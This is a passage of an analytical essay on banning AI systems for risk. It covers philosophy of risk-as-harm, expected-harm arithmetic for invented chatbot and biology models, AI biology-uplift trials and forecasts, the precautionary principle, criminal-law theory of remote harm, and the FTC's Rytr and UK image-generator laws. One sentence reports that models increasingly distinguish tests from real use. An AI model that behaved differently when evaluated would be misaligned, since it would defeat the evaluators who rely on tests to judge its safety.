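The last row is a problem because the same shock now does more harm to the person who was less likely to get it. Accepting the totals of 150 and 125 would avoid this, but Finkelstein and Placani share Bowen's intuition that the two people end up equally harmed. They could say that the risk pre-empts part of the harm of the shock, as one attacker's bullet might pre-empt another's. Bowen replies that they would still have to explain why a risk should do this, and he doubts they can.

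Bowen concludes that risk is never a harm, or is one only in a small range of cases. Either way, he argues, harm can't be what makes risk morally important, since Shooter's act matters whether her target is an adult, a baby or someone indifferent to danger. But his objections mostly deal with the accounts one at a time, which leaves room for a defender to say that risk harms different people in different ways, through autonomy for some and dignity for others. That would answer some of his objections, but not the double-counting problem, which seems to me the strongest reason to side with Bowen.

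Bowen suggests that what matters is how easily Target could have died. He borrows Timothy Williamson's comparison between a ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have moved the one on the cone. On this view, people have a right not to have others make their well-being so precarious, and Shooter violated that right even though Target lost nothing. Perry also accepts that a right can protect a secondary interest, because protecting that interest usually helps keep the core interest safe. In Feinberg's terms, Target was wronged without suffering a setback to their interests.

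### Bans, damages and injunctions

A ban can be justified even if risk is not itself a harm. If people played Shooter's game 600 times, about 100 sleepers would die. Those deaths justify a law against the game, and the law has to cover the other 500 games too because nobody can tell in advance which games will kill someone. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that might help a gang shut down a hospital.

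Counting exposure to risk as a harm would not help supporters of a ban much, since legislators would still have to decide how much risk justifies one. It would also make the after-harm reading pointless, because almost any risky product would already count as having caused harm.

Compensation is different, because courts usually award it for a loss. Rowe notes that if risks were harms, many more acts would call for compensation. The patients in the example could then claim for the month when the model was on an unprotected server, although nobody accessed it. Even if risk is not a harm, a legislature could decide to compensate people for a violation of their rights. But in the United States, the Constitution limits who can bring such a claim in federal court.

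The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court readily accepted that these people had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2021). The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in the company's internal files, and the Court held by five votes to four that this group could not sue for damages over them.

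Those 6,332 people were in much the same position as Target. A business could have asked for their reports at any time, but they had not shown that any did. The U.S. Supreme Court was persuaded that a risk of future harm alone can't support a claim for damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, used the example of a person driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver, JD Supra reports. He left open the possibility of a claim by people whom the risk had harmed in some other way, such as by causing emotional injury. That is close to Bowen's distinction between the risk and the fear that Target might feel on hearing about it.

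The Court applied a different rule to injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. A person exposed to a risk may ask for one to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". So while the model was still on the unprotected server, a hospital's patients might have been able to ask a federal court to make the developer secure it. Once the month had passed without harm, they could not have claimed damages for the exposure alone. A ban is more like an injunction than an award of damages, because it is meant to stop something from happening.

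The ruling doesn't settle the philosophical question. As the dissents show, someone could agree with Bowen about harm and still let the 6,332 sue. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that they could sue because each had established a violation of a legal right. According to National Review, Kavanaugh objected that this approach would largely let Congress control who may sue, and Thomas answered that the majority had taken away the legislature's power to create and define rights. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court had for the first time barred a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue (quoted in Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*).

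The choice of remedy therefore matters to anyone drafting an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* advises policymakers that a material risk of harm may support a suit for an injunction even when it does not support one for damages. If Congress entitled every patient to a fixed payment whenever a developer left a dangerous model unsecured, most of those claims would probably fail in federal court unless the patients could show further injury. The ruling concerns private plaintiffs, so a regulator could enforce a ban without first finding an injured patient.

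## How likely and how grave a danger must be before a ban

A legislature willing to ban an AI system for its risk still has to decide how much risk is enough. Feinberg's rule says that the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibition, but it doesn't specify how much less. An expected-harm calculation does, and working through one shows which numbers people disagree about.

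### The expected-harm calculation

As in the hospital example, a regulator multiplies probability by severity to get the expected harm, then subtracts the benefits that people would lose under a ban:

net case for a ban = (probability × severity) − benefits forgone

If the answer is positive, the ban prevents more loss than it causes. (This assumes that people obey the ban and that no milder rule would do better.)

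The figures for the following two systems are invented. A chatbot that advises people about debt has 2 million users a year, and one in ten follows bad advice that costs them £600. The total harm is £120 million a year, against £100 million that users save in professional fees. A biology model saves laboratories £60 million a year, but each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the epidemic would cost £20 trillion, and the expected harm is £20 million a year.

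On these figures the regulator should ban the chatbot, by a margin of £20 million, and leave the biology model alone, by a margin of £40 million. That may look backwards, but the chatbot hurts 200,000 people every year and the epidemic will almost certainly never happen. The ranking is fragile, though, because the biology figures are much less certain than the chatbot's:

| Assumption about the biology model | Expected harm per year | Benefits forgone per year | Result |
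|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000,000 | £20 million | £60 million | £40 million against a ban |
| The chance is 1 in 100,000 | £200 million | £60 million | £140 million for a ban |
| The chance is 1 in 100,000, but three-quarters of it would exist without the model | £50 million | £60 million | £10 million against a ban |
| The chance is 1 in 100,000, but the regulator counts at most 1 million deaths | £20 million | £60 million | £40 million against a ban |

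Raising the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 100,000 makes the case for banning the biology model seven times as strong as the case for banning the chatbot. The regulator could not learn from experience which chance was right, because at either rate, someone who watched the model for a century would very probably see no epidemic.

The third row of the table allows for marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it. If an attacker could have got most of the help they needed from textbooks, search engines and older models, a ban on this model removes only the rest of that help. Likewise, if half the people the chatbot misleads would have found equally bad advice on a website, its marginal harm is £60 million and the case for banning it disappears. A fair calculation also counts only the benefits that users could not get elsewhere, though developers have less reason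 to raise this point.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, warns that successive releases can greatly increase total risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount. Suppose ten biology models each add 1 in 1,000,000 to the chance of an epidemic, and all do the same job for the same laboratories. A regulator who compares each model's £20 million of expected harm with the full £60 million of benefit will approve all ten. Together they add £200 million of expected harm for a benefit that one model could have supplied.

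A regulator might cap the worst outcome, as in the last row, because vaccines and quarantines might really stop an epidemic at 1 million deaths. Or the regulator might worry that the worst imaginable outcome will otherwise determine every decision. At £2 million a life, the death of 8 billion people would cost £16,000 trillion, so even a 1-in-1,000,000,000 chance of human extinction each year counts as £16 million a year, and far more if future generations count too. But a regulator who adopts a cap for this second reason would pay nothing extra to keep an epidemic from killing 10 million people instead of 1 million. Demanding evidence for the probability seems better than understating the outcome.

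Safety engineers often sort risks into bands instead of relying on a single calculation. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") approach, some risks are intolerable and some are low enough to ignore. In between, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* places the Act's outright bans in the intolerable band. Someone still has to decide where each band begins, and Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

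### How researchers measure the risk

A regulator can estimate the chatbot's harm from complaints and surveys. There is no comparable record of epidemics that people started with AI, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They test whether models can answer difficult questions, run trials with human users, and ask forecasters for probabilities.

Test scores gave cause for alarm in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for the model-testing organisation METR (2026) by a researcher behind a later laboratory trial. But the questions didn't test the ability to carry out experiments.

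Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with goals and equipment but no instructions. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

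The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

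The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the trial doesn't prove that AI gave novices no help.

There were signs that AI helped modestly with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial,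 reasonably concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect" as of mid-2025.

Even an effect within that range could determine whether a ban is justified in the invented biology case. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic without the model is 1 in 200,000, which amounts to £100 million of expected harm. Suppose also, though this is a big assumption, that the chance rises in proportion to novices' success. If the model multiplies success by 1.42, it adds £42 million of expected harm, which is less than its £60 million benefit. If it multiplies success by 2.62, it adds £162 million, and the regulator should ban it. The regulator can't tell from the trial which multiplier is right.

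The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), suggests why newer models might make a difference. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. In their last attempts, 27 of them combined the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, so poor lab technique doesn't explain all the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find that AI helps novices more, but confirming that would require running one.

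*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that needed no laboratory. The novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop some attackers. But they had only eight weeks of half-days, while a determined group could take years or hire someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

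### When people dispute the probabilities

Forecasters try to work out what a laboratory result implies about the chance of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The outbreak could be deliberate or accidental, with or without AI. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If each life is valued at £2 million, the expected harm from an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is £10 million at the low end of that range and £2 billion at the high end.

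Combining the forecasts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three advisers put the biology model's chance of causing an epidemic at 1 in 10,000,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the regulator uses the median, 1 in 1,000,000, it allows the model, and it would do so however high the most worried adviser's estimate was. The average is about 1 in 3,000, almost entirely because of her estimate, and it makes the expected harm nearly £7 billion, so a regulator using the average bans the model.

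A regulator can make some progress by calculating how likely an epidemic must be for a ban to break even. If a ban would forgo £60 million of benefits and the epidemic would cost £20 trillion, that probability is about 1 in 333,000. Advisers who estimate the probability at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 should therefore both support a ban, despite the tenfold difference. Disagreement matters to the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as the three advisers' estimates do.

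Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that good forecasts usually rest on past frequencies, as in car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as in predictions of asteroid impacts. Forecasts of extinction by AI have neither basis. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because she could overestimate very rare events a hundredfold with little effect on her score. They add that a liberal government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a guess which reasonable people reject is a poor reason. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

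The forecasts of the laboratory trial give this argument some support. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closer, but they too expected AI to double the success rate. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, and they could agree more without being more accurate.

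Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a ban on a biology model than against a ban based on the risk of extinction, because outbreaks and laboratory accidents have happened before and researchers can test at least some of the steps by which AI might help an attacker.

There is also a good reply to both, which is that a regulator who refuses to use a probability still relies on one. A regulator who lets the biology model go on sale is acting as if the chance of an epidemic were below the break-even point. If that assumption is wrong and the regulator waits for proof, the proof may not come until there is an epidemic.

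This reply is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. METR's post accepts that a model might run at a somewhat higher risk for a few months while researchers finish a trial, provided the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. The developer can't do so once it has published the model's files.

A last invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the biology model's yearly chance of causing an epidemic is either 1 in 10,000,000 or 1 in 200,000, and the two are equally likely. A one-year trial will reveal which is right. The expected harm is £2 million a year in the good case and £100 million in the bad one. The average is £51 million, so releasing the model looks worthwhile for its £60 million of benefits. Over ten years the choices compare as follows:

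| Decision | Expected net gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish the model's files now | £90 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only after a good result | £261 million |
| Sell access now and withdraw it after a bad result | £270 million |

The regulator should let the developer sell access at once but make it wait before publishing the files, even though the yearly risk is the same. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so finding out would cost little by comparison. This argument is weak in assuming that one trial would settle the matter, since the Active Site trial did not.

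### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early bans often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that scientific uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to postpone measures against it. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It covers only cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require a ban, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it.

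A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A strong version would ban nearly every AI system, including the debt chatbot, because no developer could prove that it was safe. Bengio and colleagues explain that tests before release can't anticipate every way a general-purpose model might fail, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

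Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. Almost any technology has some chance above zero of causing a disaster, so their argument depends heavily on how bad extinction would be. Even if they are right about the law, states could meet a duty to reduce the risk with a ban or with something milder.

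The EU courts have taken a middle position. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the manufacturer challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to speed their growth. Regulators feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The court upheld the ban, although nobody had proved this would happen and the EU's scientific committee saw no immediate danger. It held that regulators need not wait for proof that a risk is real and serious, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. It also held that they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and that the measure must be proportionate.

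A ban on the biology model might well pass this test, since the regulator could point to expert-level test scores and to novices' progress in the laboratory. A ban based on what some future system might do would be harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence about future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Whether a court would call that hypothetical probably depends on how closely the systems studied resemble the one the regulator wants to ban.

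The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Bans create risks too, so a strong precautionary principle counts against the ban as well as the product. If laboratories can't use the biology model, they may take two years longer to develop a vaccine, and people may die in the meantime. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, so a regulator who had to avoid every unproven danger could neither ban the model nor allow it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of a new product more readily than the dangers of going without it.

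Sunstein's objection defeats a precautionary principle that applies to any possible harm, but a defender can restrict the principle to the worst harms. Sunstein himself proposes a limited version of this, which he calls an anti-catastrophe principle. When an outcome would be catastrophic and regulators can't put a probability on it, they may choose the option whose worst result is least bad. He wants them to consider the cost of that choice and to check that the precaution doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

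The worst result of allowing the biology model is 10 million deaths. If the worst result of a ban is slower research, the regulator should ban the model under this rule. But if a ban could leave the world without a vaccine for a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people, the worst results are equally bad and the rule no longer favours the ban. Supporters of the ban would then have to show that the model is much more likely to cause an epidemic than to help end one, which brings them back to estimating probabilities.

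It is also unclear when the rule applies. Forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak, but the middle half of their estimates differed by a factor of up to 200. People who find even rough estimates informative will keep using expected harm, while those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such estimates are worthless have more reason to look at worst cases. Scepticism about the probabilities can therefore strengthen the case for a ban, if the catastrophe is a real possibility and the ban would sacrifice little.

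### Deciding before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues say regulators face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report doesn't recommend a policy. Its contributors, who include Kapoor (writing group) and Narayanan (senior adviser), disagree on some points.

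The report shows that the evidence is much better for some risks than for others. AI-generated fraud and intimate images have already hurt people, although nobody has good figures on how many. Criminals are using AI in cyberattacks. For biological weapons, researchers still can't tell how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the physical work limits attackers. A single rule about how much proof a ban needs would therefore be too strict for some of these risks or too loose for others.

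In 2025, several AI companies couldn't rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards rather than withholding them. The METR post suggests building such safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because they can take months to develop.

A legislature could prepare in the same way, by passing a restriction that comes into force only if a trial finds a large enough effect. The forecasters' answers suggest how large that might be. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to 400 expected deaths a year. Some of that increase may reflect what the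 result would imply about AI progress in general, so banning the tested models might not prevent all 400 deaths.

Legislators would also have to keep the trigger up to date. Paz (2025) objects in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulators can't list the likelihood and severity of AI harms in advance, partly because companies change their behaviour in response to the rules. A developer who knew the restriction depended on novices' success in a laboratory might sell a tool for experts instead. The restriction would then never take effect, and the regulator could learn little about how much the tool helped experts from the Active Site trial, which tested only novices.

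## Banning a tool when its users do the harm

The debt chatbot can hurt people by giving bad advice, but the biology model causes harm only if someone decides to start an epidemic with it. A regulator can treat that decision as a probability when calculating the risk. A court that sends the developer to prison also needs a reason to hold her responsible for someone else's crime. Criminal law has long punished people before anyone gets hurt, and legal theorists have tried to set limits on this, especially where the harm depends on another person's choice.

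### Crimes that need no injury

An endangerment offence is complete as soon as someone creates a danger. Suppose a man drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming and they narrowly miss each other, he has put its driver at risk, which German criminal lawyers call concrete endangerment. If the road is empty, he has endangered nobody, but Duff and Marshall explain that he would still be guilty of dangerous driving under English law, because he took the risk that someone was there.

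To prove an abstract endangerment offence, the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. Lawyers use the term both for driving dangerously on a road that happens to be empty and for driving over the alcohol limit. Duff and Marshall think this is misleading, because the driver on the empty road did something dangerous and was lucky, whereas someone who can drive safely over the limit doesn't endanger anyone, even abstractly.

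Possession offences apply even earlier. The UK's Explosive Substances Act 1883 makes it a crime to knowingly have explosives in suspicious circumstances, unless the person can show a lawful purpose. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids anyone to keep a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may be allowed to keep a small sample of an agent but not a tankful. A capability ban on AI would resemble these laws, except that a model has no equivalent of quantity, because its owner can run a single copy of the files on as many computers as they have.

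Preparation offences can cover almost any conduct. The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime for anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism, or to help someone else commit one, to do anything in preparation for it, which could include hiring a van.

| Type of offence | Example | What the prosecution must prove | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete endangerment | Narrowly missing an oncoming car | Dangerous conduct that put someone at risk | Training a model so carelessly that it starts breaking into a hospital's network |
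| Abstract endangerment | Driving over the alcohol limit | That the driver was over the limit | Training a very large model without a required licence |
| Possession | Keeping explosives | Knowing possession in suspicious circumstances | Keeping a copy of the flaw-finding model |
| Preparation | Hiring a van for a terrorist attack | Any step towards the attack, with the intention | Collecting stolen passwords to train a model for attacking hospitals |

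Intention matters most when the conduct looks innocent. Prosecutors could use a preparation offence against a gang that trains its own model, but few developers of general-purpose systems intend anyone to commit a crime with them. A ban on those systems has to work more like the alcohol limit or the law on explosives, which can apply without proof that anyone intended harm.

### When a user's crime counts against the toolmaker

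Remote harm follows from an act only through later events or other people's free choices. The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch set out the problem in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). Some remote harms build up from many small contributions. A whole town dumping rubbish in a river may make people ill, even though one person's rubbish would not. Ten thousand fake reviews can likewise make a star rating worthless, although a single one hardly misleads anybody. Other remote harms depend on what someone else decides to do, as when a person leaves a gun in a parked car and a thief takes it and shoots somebody. An attack on a hospital using the flaw-finding model is a harm of this second kind.

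Von Hirsch asked when it is fair to treat the thief's crime as partly the gun owner's doing. He and Andrew Simester argue in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011) that the owner must have some "normative involvement" in the crime. An owner who leaves the gun in the car so that the thief can use it has joined in the thief's project, but one who forgot it there has not. The argument for this test is that adults are responsible for their own choices. If we had to answer for whatever other people freely did with the things we make, sell or say, everyone's freedom would be limited by what the worst people might do.

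The test fails to cover a dealer who sells guns to anyone with cash and avoids asking questions, because he doesn't share any buyer's purpose. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's *Preventive Justice* (2014) suggests a way to hold him liable. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but worry that legislatures too readily criminalise conduct further and further removed from any injury. They would hold someone liable for what other people may do later if he encouraged or helped them, or if the harm was foreseeable and he had an obligation to prevent it. The dealer plausibly has such an obligation.

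It is harder to say whether an AI developer also has such a duty. Because the scope of these duties is so uncertain, Duff and Marshall think a prudent legislature would spell them out in advance, as it does with rules on who may own a gun and how to store it.

The American legal philosopher Douglas Husak offers a fuller test. In *Overcriminalization* (2007) he sets four conditions for any offence that is meant to reduce a risk:

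1. The risk must be substantial.
2. The offence must actually reduce it.
3. The harm must be one that the state could punish someone for causing directly and on purpose.
4. The offender must be culpable to some degree for the risk of that harm, and not merely for breaking a rule.

The second condition is a problem for any country whose criminals can download the banned model from abroad. The third rules out banning the flaw-finding model to protect security consultants' fees, because deliberately taking a competitor's customers isn't a crime. The fourth protects the careful developer who keeps her model on a guarded machine. Husak is stricter here than Duff and Marshall, who think breaking a fair rule can be wrong enough to deserve punishment.

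Duff and Marshall report that Husak also proposes a majority test, under which more than half of those who commit such an offence must be causing harm or creating an unjustified risk. He accepts that a workable law will sometimes cover harmless people because the authorities can't distinguish them from the others, but he thinks we should tolerate this only reluctantly.

### Rytr's review generator

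The FTC's case against Rytr, the review-writing service, was civil, but it is still a good test of these limits because the agency took opposing positions on it within 15 months.

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 settings for text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. One setting generated customer reviews, and the FTC's *Complaint*, from September 2024, includes samples. When a user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software produced a review by a thrilled owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat, neither of which the user had mentioned. Another user who asked about a local roofing company got a testimonial from a roofer who said he had been a customer for two years.

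According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another had produced over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, or about one every 68 seconds around the clock.

The first of the FTC's two charges was that Rytr had supplied others with the means of deception. This kind of liability goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. Since the shops knew the truth, the company argued that it had deceived nobody, but the Court held it responsible for giving the shops a way to deceive their customers.

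The second charge was that the service was unfair to consumers. The FTC argued that readers couldn't tell these reviews from real ones, that honest businesses would lose sales to dishonest ones, and that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. Two consumer groups commented on the resulting settlement. Truth in Advertising (2024) emphasised that customers didn't have to enter anything about their own experience with a product. Consumer Reports (2024) said fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that make the abuse easier.

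Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned it for 20 years from advertising or selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" a way of generating customer reviews. This was a narrow deployment ban. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* notes that it did not restrict the company's other tools. A customer could presumably have used the blog-writing tool to generate something very like a review.

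Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the earlier cases concerned products that were deceptive in themselves, such as mislabelled art, or that had no real use except breaking the law, such as the punch boards that shops used for illegal lotteries. Rytr's tool, however, could help an honest customer write a first draft. If the possibility of misuse were enough, he wrote, the FTC could prosecute the makers of pencils and printers.

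Ferguson drew on copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Sony keep selling its Betamax video recorder, even though people could use it to copy television programmes illegally, because it was capable of substantial lawful use. In 2005 the Court found that the makers of Grokster and similar file-sharing software could be liable because they had distributed it to promote infringement. Ferguson would accept a case against the supplier of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it unlawfully. One of his precedents involved a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another firm and did nothing when it learned that the firm was cheating buyers.

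His position is close to Simester and von Hirsch's. Grokster's makers had joined in their users' project, while Sony had not. Knowledge is a slightly looser test than purpose, since the clockmaker may not have wanted anyone to be cheated. The knowledge test still ties liability to something the supplier did wrong.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the FTC's failure to show that anyone had posted any of these reviews. She also thought the invented details might be useful. For example, a woman who reads a draft about reduced shedding might realise that her own dog is shedding more since she changed shampoo, and warn other buyers. Even if Rytr had broken the law, she wrote, a complete ban on its review service went too far. Lekas, writing for a software industry group, added that FTC chair Lina Khan's example of this kind of liability was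 an AI tool designed to deceive, which is not obviously what Rytr had made.

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman and the commission had only two members, who voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The decision followed a White House plan for the agency to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy describes it as the first FTC action to carry out that plan. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC had reopened decisions on its own initiative only a handful of times in the past 25 years, nearly always to modify them.

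The FTC found in its new order that Rytr fitted none of the recognised situations. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing for its customers to pass on, its product was not inherently deceptive, and the complaint didn't allege that it knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. The same day, the agency sent warning letters to 10 companies about possible breaches of its rule on consumer reviews, so it was still pursuing those who might post fake reviews.

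The FTC was right that its original case lacked evidence. The tool had been on sale for more than three years, and an agency with investigative powers should have been able to find at least one review online that matched the tool's output. But the new order is less convincing on whether harm was likely. It is hard to think of an honest reason to produce 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. Comparing the tool to a pencil ignores marginal risk, because a person with a pencil has to make up each fake review herself.

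Husak's conditions suggest a different objection to the ban. The risk was probably substantial, and the state may punish fraud. But once general chatbots could write the same reviews, banning one company's tool may have prevented very little. We also can't apply his majority test, because the FTC counted the heavy users but didn't say how many people used the review setting in total. A limit on reviews per subscriber would have hindered the handbag seller without affecting the dog owner. The FTC could also have required Rytr to ask customers about their own experience before generating anything.

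### Generators of child abuse images and "nudification" tools

British legislators have been much more willing to ban image generators for what their users do. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Section 72 covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and section 99 covers generators of "purported intimate images", including "nudification" tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. Both sections define "thing" to include a program, electronic information or a service, so they apply to a model's files as well as to an app.

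| | Rytr order (US) | Child abuse image generators (UK, section 72) | Intimate image generators (UK, section 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Advertising or selling | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying | Making, adapting or supplying |
| Tools covered | Services dedicated to writing customer reviews, or offered for it | Things made or adapted for creating the images | Things that a reasonable person would consider made, adapted or supplied for creating the images |
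| Main defence for a supplier | None | Did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was | Took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented |
| Maximum penalty | No prison, as the case was civil | Five years in prison | Three years in prison |
| Status | Set aside in December 2025 | Not yet in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The two UK offences differ because adults can consent. A couple may want a fake nude of one of them, and that harms nobody, so section 99 gives suppliers a defence if they prove they took precautions against images of people who hadn't agreed. Section 72 has no such defence because children can't consent. It also makes possessing the generator a crime, except for people such as police officers and anyone who received it unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

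A generator built for child abuse images easily meets most of Husak's conditions. The risk is as high as possible because any ordinary use produces an illegal image. The state already punishes people who make such images. Whoever adapted the generator for this purpose is culpable on any theory, including Simester and von Hirsch's. Only the second condition is in doubt, because copies may keep circulating privately after the ban.

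The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an EU amending law, in force since 27 July, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The AI Act does not apply to people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so the EU ban, unlike the UK's possession offence, probably does not cover someone who keeps a generator on a home computer. That conduct is left to national criminal law.

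American law may leave less room for such bans, because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show children in sexual situations, including computer-generated ones. The Court had earlier upheld laws against real child pornography because making it involves abusing a child, but a computer-generated image of a child who doesn't exist involves no such crime. The government argued that abusers might use the images to seduce children or to encourage themselves. The Court called this link "contingent and indirect", because the harm depended on later crimes that might not happen. It pointed out that an abuser can also lure a child with sweets or a video game.

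This is the constitutional version of the argument about remote harm. The Court held that the government couldn't suppress protected speech because of what viewers might choose to do, though it didn't deny that some might go on to abuse children.

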